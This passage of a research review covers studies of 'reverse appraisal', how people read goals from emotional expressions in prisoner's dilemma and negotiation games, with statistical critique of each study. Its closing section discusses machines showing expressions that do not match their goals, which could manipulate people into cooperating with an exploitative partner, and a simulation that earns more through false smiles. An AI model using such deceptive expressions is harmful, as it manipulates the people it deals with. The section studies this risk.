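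This explanation fits reverse appraisal, but Antos and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it. The buyer in the phone sale also followed a script, yet its emotions affected concessions. The results may differ because sellers met the buyer only once, while participants in the coin game could meet the same strategy three times in a row and learn what to expect.

### A person or a program

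Reverse appraisal may require the observer to believe that the counterpart has a mind, even though the counterpart doesn't need to have feelings. De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2013) tested this in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*. All participants faced a computer program, but only some were told so, while others were told that another participant controlled the character they saw.

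In a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the counterpart played tit-for-tat and showed either the cooperative or the competitive expressions from the 2014 paper's first experiment. People who thought they faced a human cooperated in 73% of rounds when the expressions were cooperative and 55% when they were competitive. People who thought they faced a program cooperated in 64% and 54% of rounds, a difference that was not significant. In a second experiment, which used the phone sale, people gave up 287 points to an angry counterpart they thought was human and 102 to a neutral one. With a program, they gave up 167 points when it was angry and 157 when it was neutral.

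De Melo and colleagues analysed the two beliefs separately and did not report a test of whether the effects of emotion differed between them. The paper's figures suggest that the difference could easily be due to chance in the prisoner's dilemma, where the analysis included only 84 people. The difference is much larger in the negotiation, where anger added 185 points for a supposed human and about 10 for a program, but that analysis included only 72 people.

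The negotiation result is hard to reconcile with the 2011 study, which found a clear difference between angry and happy computer agents. The 2011 paper states that participants knew they were dealing with a computer. But the same three researchers describe this as ambiguous in their 2013 paper, partly because they had given the agents human names. They make the same point about their earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, so participants may have responded to Ethan as they would to a person. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which areas linked to thinking about other minds were more active when people played against humans than against computers.

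De Melo, Khooshabeh and colleagues (2018) later tested the difference directly in *Shaping Cooperation between Humans and Agents with Emotion Expressions and Framing*. In their experiment, 281 people played three rounds with each of 18 counterparts, half of them supposedly human. The software made each participant's first two choices so that everyone saw the important expressions, and participants decided only in the third round. This also prevented tit-for-tat from magnifying small differences over many rounds.

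People cooperated most with counterparts that showed cooperative expressions, less with neutral ones and least with competitive ones. They also cooperated more with supposed humans than with programs, except when the expressions were competitive. So people seem to give a human the benefit of the doubt unless the human looks pleased to have exploited them. De Melo and colleagues also found that people cooperated less when the game's description emphasized exploitation, even though the payoffs were the same, but the description did not change the effect of the expressions.

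### Faces from two cultures

All of this might depend on a shared culture. De Melo, Terada and Santos (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, ran a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with 468 people in the United States and 477 in Japan. The counterpart was supposedly a human or a machine, and its face looked either white or Japanese. These are the percentages of rounds in which people cooperated:

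| Counterpart's expressions | Face from another culture | Face from own culture |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 45.4 | 45.6 |
| Neutral | 38.6 | 37.4 |
| Competitive | 29.3 | 29.0 |

The difference between cooperative and competitive expressions was significant in both columns, and the results did not differ significantly between the two countries. This extends the 2014 finding beyond American participants, though only to one other rich country. No comparison with the neutral faces reached significance.

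When the face came from another culture, people cooperated more with supposed humans (41.2%) than with machines (34.5%). This bias was not significant when the expressions were cooperative, or when the face came from the participant's own culture. De Melo and colleagues conclude that the right expressions can overcome people's tendency to treat machines as outsiders. But a non-significant difference doesn't show that people treated humans and machines equally.

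### Actions and reputation

The main limit on the 2014 finding is that expressions matter much less than what the counterpart does. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, De Melo and Terada (2020) had 321 people each play against one of two strategies. The generous strategy always returned cooperation and sometimes forgave defection. The extortionate strategy began by defecting, then cooperated just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the participant, while usually earning more than they did.

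Setting aside the other factors, strategy accounted for 22.5% of the variation in cooperation and emotion for 2.4%. Cooperative expressions significantly increased cooperation with the generous counterpart but not with the extortionate one. People also rated the extortionate counterpart's emotions as less genuine. Gratch and de Melo note elsewhere that an expression people consider fake may have little effect or even backfire.

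The evidence that the effect of emotion differs between the strategies is less certain. The standard test for a difference fell short of significance (p = .068). De Melo and Terada then tested whether people cooperated more with the generous counterpart that showed cooperative expressions than in the other three conditions, and found a very strong result. But generosity itself had such a large effect that this result could appear even if expressions worked equally well with both strategies.

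The study also measured participants' feelings, as the 2014 paper had recommended. The counterpart's expressions affected cooperation mainly by changing how likely participants thought the counterpart was to cooperate next, and had no significant effect on participants' joy. This seems to favor the inferential path over the affective path, but the evidence is limited because participants reported their feelings in each round before they saw the counterpart's reaction, so the study didn't capture any immediate response to the face. Participants also weren't asked about the counterpart's appraisals, so the results don't show how they formed their expectations.

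In *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, de Melo, Terada and Santos (2021) told 711 people before the game that their counterpart's reputation was good, bad or unknown, supposedly based on earlier questionnaires. Over 20 rounds, strategy accounted for 18.3% of the variation in cooperation, reputation for 1.6% and emotion for 1.5%. People cooperated significantly more with cooperative expressions than with neutral ones, which the 2019 study had been unable to show. The paper reports no sign that emotion mattered less with extortionate counterparts, although it used the same two kinds of strategy.

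Participants also rated the counterpart's reputation after the game, and cooperative expressions led to better ratings than competitive ones. De Melo and colleagues argue that people use emotions to decide whom to forgive. In their results, an exploitative player could keep a good reputation by showing cooperative emotions, and a generous player with a bad reputation needed such emotions to recover fully. These last two findings are based on separate tests in 18 groups of about 40 people, which checked only whether each group's average rating differed from zero. Two groups could therefore have nearly the same average, with only one counted as different from zero.

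## Human faces, computational models and the theory's reception

The prisoner's dilemma experiments described so far used animated characters, whose faces show one clear emotion at a moment the experimenters choose. Human faces are harder to interpret, because a player may smile out of politeness, embarrassment or surprise, and may try to hide what they feel.

### Smiles between real players

Stratou, Hoegen and colleagues, in *Emotional Signaling in a Social Dilemma* (2015), recorded 93 pairs of people playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma over a video link. The players could see each other but not talk. They played for lottery tickets. Each player got 5 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got none. Software rated how positive and how negative each face looked, and the researchers averaged these ratings over the whole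 game.

The more positive a player's face was, the more likely the opponent was to defect after a round of mutual cooperation (p = .0015). But in the 2014 paper, a smile after mutual cooperation made people more cooperative. Both results fit the idea that a smile marks someone as a cooperator, because an observer can use that information either to cooperate safely or to exploit. Exploiting a cooperator was also more tempting in this study because it earned twice as much as cooperating, while in the 2014 experiments it earned 7 points instead of 5.

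Gratch and de Melo cite this study as evidence that reverse appraisal operates between real people, but they overstate the result when they write that a player's smiles predicted cooperative choices. Across all players, positive expressions did not significantly predict any cooperative choice, and some links appeared only when the researchers analysed prosocial and self-interested players separately. By contrast, players who showed more negative expressions were more likely to betray a cooperating opponent (p = .037) and to retaliate (p = .036), though the researchers ran many such tests and some results could have reached significance by chance.

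Averaging expressions over a whole game also hides the order of events and which event each expression was a reaction to. Someone who smiles ruefully after a betrayal gets a more positive average, even though the betrayal may have caused the smile.

Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch (2017), in *Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas*, looked at single rounds instead. They trained a statistical model on data from 296 players of the same game to predict the opponent's next move from the earlier moves and the player's face in the six seconds after each result.

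| Basis for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Opponent always cooperates | 60.1% |
| Opponent plays tit-for-tat | 70.8% |
| Faces alone | 58.1% |
| Moves alone | 74.2% |
| Moves and faces | 74.4% |

Faces improved the predictions by only 0.2 percentage points, although their contribution was statistically significant in a separate test. They helped more after a defection than after mutual cooperation, perhaps because players who cooperate steadily have less to work out.

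The effect of a smile in this model depended on who had exploited whom. If a player exploited the opponent and smiled, the opponent was more likely to defect next. Reverse appraisal predicts this effect, which the 2014 experiments failed to detect. If the opponent exploited the player and the player smiled, the opponent was more likely to cooperate. Hoegen and colleagues suggest that this second smile signals forgiveness. It is harder to explain as reverse appraisal, since few goals would make someone pleased to lose everything, and it looks more like a message to the opponent than a judgement of the result. The researchers read both patterns from the model's fitted curves and did not report a test of the difference between them.

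Other work from Gratch's group suggests that smiles don't simply express pleasure. Gratch, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Felt emotion and social context determine the intensity of smiles*, link smiling in a competitive video game to the social situation as well as to feelings. Lei and Gratch (2019), in *Smiles Signal Surprise in a Social Dilemma*, link it to surprise. If a player smiles after mutual cooperation out of surprise, an observer who takes the smile as a sign of pleasure has misread the player. An observer who recognized the surprise could learn mainly what the player had expected, and only indirectly what the player wants.

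### Participants' feelings during play

The 2014 paper did not measure observers' own feelings, so it could not show whether expressions work through them. To address this, Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues reanalysed de Melo and Terada's 2020 experiment in *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2022). The experiment had paired generous and extortionate strategies with cooperative and competitive expressions. After each of the 20 rounds, the 319 participants had reported whether they felt joy, anger, regret, sadness or nothing in particular, which produced 6,380 reports.

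The original analysis had found no significant effect of the counterpart's expressions on joy. The new one separated joy at mutual cooperation from joy at exploiting the counterpart, and found a clear effect. People felt relatively more joy at cooperating when the counterpart showed cooperative expressions, and relatively more joy at exploiting it when it showed competitive ones. These two effects may have cancelled out in the original average. The pattern appeared with both of the counterpart's strategies, and its expressions influenced people's feelings more than its strategy did.

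This supports the first half of the affective path, from the expression to the observer's feelings. There was less support for the second half, from feelings to behaviour. The result of a round predicted a participant's next move better than their reported joy did, although joy at mutual cooperation was somewhat linked to cooperating again. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues describe the overall link between feelings and the next move as weak, so inference could still be the main influence on behaviour.

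They also argue against simple contagion, which should make people happier after any smile. In the round after a counterpart's smile, 51% of people facing the generous, cooperative-looking counterpart reported joy, but very few of those facing the other three did. The low figures for the other three are the stronger evidence, because the joy in the first group could also have come from the good results that counterpart gave people.

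The whole study warrants caution for two reasons. Participants knew that their counterpart would see the emotion they reported, so they may have chosen it for effect. Someone whose counterpart openly enjoys exploiting them may also feel free to admit the same pleasure. And the 6,380 reports are weaker evidence than that many independent observations would be, because each person supplied 20 of them.

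### Three models of the inference

Designers of a computational model must specify each step from seeing a face to forming an expectation. In *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision-Making* (2012), De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues built such a model from earlier versions of the imagined games in the 2014 paper. They wanted to predict whether a participant would think the agent likely to cooperate in the next round, so a prediction was correct if it matched the participant's opinion, not the agent's actual move.

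They compared three versions of the model. The first used only the outcome of the round, and the second added the agent's expression. In the third, the expression affected expectations only through four appraisals: goal conduciveness, self-blame, participant-blame and coping potential (whether the agent could deal with the consequences). This third version first estimated how likely each appraisal was, given the expression. After a smile, the probability that participants would think the agent liked the result was .970. It then combined the appraisals with the outcome. If the agent seemed to like the result, blame nobody and be able to cope, the estimated probability that the participant would expect cooperation was .640 after mutual cooperation but .243 after the agent had exploited the participant.

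De Melo and colleagues ran three tests, with these percentages of correct predictions:

| Test | Outcome only | Outcome and expression | Outcome, expression and appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions like those in the training data | 62.4 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| A smile after exploitation, left out of the training data | 81.8 | 56.8 | 81.8 |
| Typed appraisals with no expression | 57.5 | 57.5 | 66.7 |

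Expressions clearly helped in the first test, but appraisals added nothing. In the second test, the version with expressions had been trained on no examples of a smile after exploitation, so its predictions were random. The version with appraisals could apply what it had learned about smiles after other outcomes. Yet the simplest version did as well as the one with appraisals by always predicting that people would expect defection.

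The third test gives better support for appraisals. The model had learned from faces how appraisals relate to expectations, and what it learned partly carried over to people who had read sentences instead. But the comparison was uneven, because only the version with appraisals could use the sentences. Gratch and de Melo later wrote that the model outperformed versions without appraisals. This is true only of the second and third tests, and in the second the model only tied with the simplest version.

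Wu, Baker, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2018) modelled a similar inference without separate appraisal variables. As Ong and colleagues describe the experiment, participants read about a woman who put white powder in a colleague's coffee. They learned whether the colleague died and how the woman reacted, then judged whether she had thought the powder was sugar or poison and whether she had wanted to harm her colleague. If the colleague dies and she looks surprised, for example, she probably thought it was sugar.

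The model combines her action, the outcome and her expression to estimate her beliefs and desires together. Wu and colleagues set its starting probabilities using one group of people and tested its predictions on another. Ong and colleagues report that it accurately tracked participants' judgements. Gratch and de Melo call it mostly atheoretical, because no appraisal theory determines which mental states an observer can infer, but it covers false beliefs, which the 2012 model leaves out. Its success suggests that a model can capture these judgements without representing appraisals as a separate step, though this doesn't show that people skip that step.

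The third model, by Terada, de Melo and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (2025), infers how much a player values the other player's payoff. It represents this as an angle, θ, and calculates the value of each outcome to the player as follows:

U = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff

A player at 0° cares only about their own payoff, while a player at 45° weighs both players' payoffs equally. With the payoffs from the 2014 paper, the player at 0° values mutual cooperation at 5 and exploiting the other player at 7. The player at 45° values them at about 7.1 and 6.4, and so prefers mutual cooperation.

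The model next turns the four values into positive shares that add up to 1:

V = exp(κU) / Σ exp(κU)

The sum covers all four outcomes, and κ sets how strongly differences in value matter. The probability that the player cooperates is the sum of the shares for the two outcomes in which they cooperate. This simplifies the choice by treating players as if they could choose an outcome, when they control only their own move.

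The model calculates the probability of joy by dividing the share for the actual outcome by the largest of the four shares. The probability of regret is 1 minus this figure. With the 2014 payoffs and κ set to 1, the model gives a player at 45° a probability of 1 of smiling after mutual cooperation and 0.49 after exploiting the other player. For a selfish player, the probabilities are 0.14 and 1. The model has no separate variable for blame. It treats a player's dissatisfaction as anger if the other player exploited them, and as regret after mutual cooperation or after they exploited the other player.

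An observer in the model starts with a guess about θ based on the counterpart's reputation, then updates it each round by Bayes's rule, using the counterpart's move and expression. In one game, the counterpart had a bad reputation but was generous and showed cooperative expressions, and the observer's estimate of θ rose from 0° to 41° over 20 rounds.

Terada and colleagues tested the model on the 711 people in the 2021 reputation study. Its estimates of θ correlated at .36 with participants' final ratings of the counterpart's reputation, and its predictions of cooperation correlated at .42 with their expectations, so it explains roughly 13% and 18% of the variation. Terada and colleagues call this moderate and point out that some people may ignore expressions or reputation.

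They did not compare the model with one that used only moves, so the correlations don't show that expressions improved its predictions. Strategy had a much larger effect than emotion on cooperation in that study, and the model's predictions also clustered by strategy, so moves alone might have produced much of the fit.

### Use by other researchers and doubts about faces

Ong and colleagues adopt the term "reverse appraisal" and credit it to de Melo and colleagues. They list it as one of seven kinds of reasoning about emotions, including recognizing an emotion from a face and predicting how someone will feel. Their definition is broader than the one in the 2014 paper because it covers beliefs as well as goals and isn't tied to games.

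They also identify two weaknesses in existing models. Both the 2014 paper and Wu and colleagues assume that observers recognize emotions perfectly. Most models also represent an emotion by a label such as "angry", although anger about a bad result has different implications from anger about the unfair process that led to it.

Houlihan, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions*, cite the 2014 paper as showing that observers combine expressions with actions to infer intentions, appraisals and future behaviour. They also cite studies suggesting that faces are a poor basis for such inferences, in which people could not distinguish the faces of those welcoming a relative home from military service from the faces of bystanders at a terrorist attack. Lei, Stefanov and Gratch, in *Emotion or expressivity?*, respond to related doubts about whether emotion is a valid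 scientific concept by comparing measures of specific emotions with measures of how expressive someone is overall.

These doubts don't rule out reverse appraisal as a theory about observers, because people may reason this way even when faces mislead them. Houlihan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that they do. They used 88 silent, five-second clips from a British game show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a jackpot, worth about $25,600 on average. The 93 observers saw one contestant's reaction and guessed what both had chosen. They were right 36.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

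When both contestants had tried to steal and left with nothing, observers identified the outcome only 15.9% of the time, and usually thought the two had shared the money. To explain this, Houlihan and colleagues asked one group what contestants would feel after each outcome, and another group what emotions they saw in the clips. Their model then picked the outcomes whose expected emotions best matched those seen in each clip. Its predictions correlated at .88 with observers' guesses, including the mistaken ones. The correlation was .71 for a rival model, which assumed that observers know what contestants' faces look like after each outcome.

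This suggests that people interpret faces using a theory of emotion that can be consistently wrong. However, the observers were inferring an unknown event from a face, which is the opposite of reverse appraisal. Someone playing the game knows the outcome, which should make the face easier to interpret.

### Machines and faked expressions

Gratch and de Melo propose that machines should use reverse appraisal to understand people. Much existing software tries to label the emotion in a face. They want software to combine the expression with the situation to infer what the person believes, wants and intends. In their view, a machine that took every smile as approval would make mistakes, since a player may smile because they have just exploited someone.

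They support the proposal with the finding that moves and faces together predict behaviour better than faces alone. The more relevant comparison is with moves alone, and the 2017 study by Hoegen and colleagues found that adding faces to moves hardly improved the predictions. Context may therefore be essential for interpreting a face, even if the face adds little information beyond the context.

Repeated observation could help. In *What Do You Care About*, Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023) independently propose a logical method for inferring a person's values from emotions and events. In their example, a robot sees its user get upset after dropping a cup of coffee, but can't tell whether the user cares about the cup or the coffee. If the user later drops an empty cup and isn't upset, the robot can conclude that the user cares about the coffee. Luo and colleagues have not tested the method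 on people.

Gratch and de Melo also want machines to convey their goals through emotional expressions. A machine would judge each event against its goals and show the matching emotion, so that people could infer what it is trying to do. But a machine's expression need not match its goal. In the felt-emotion study, people facing an extortionate counterpart took relatively more pleasure in cooperating if its expressions were cooperative. Angelika-Nikita and colleagues acknowledge that machines could manipulate people this way, but they oppose a ban on emotional machines because an expression of regret can signal a real intention to make amends even if the machine feels nothing. They suggest judging such expressions by their purpose, although the person who sees them may have no way of knowing that purpose.

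Hoegen, Gratch and colleagues note in *Signals of Emotion Regulation in a Social Dilemma* (2019) that people know their facial expressions influence others and may control them strategically. *Your Smile Gives You Away*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, describes a 2016 negotiation study in which people often misjudged honesty because they trusted smiles and other reassuring cues that more often accompanied dishonesty.

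Gratch and de Melo leave open whether and how people detect misleading expressions, and how they respond when they do. They suspect the answer depends partly on the medium, since people tend to regard words as easier to fake than faces.

In a simulation in the 2017 study, Hoegen and colleagues used their model as an artificial opponent and searched for the sequence of moves and expressions that would earn the most against it. A player with a neutral face could earn at most 70 lottery tickets in ten rounds. A player who chose the most effective expressions could defect eight times and earn 90. But the artificial opponent could not learn that the smiles were false, and Hoegen and colleagues expect real people would change their strategy.
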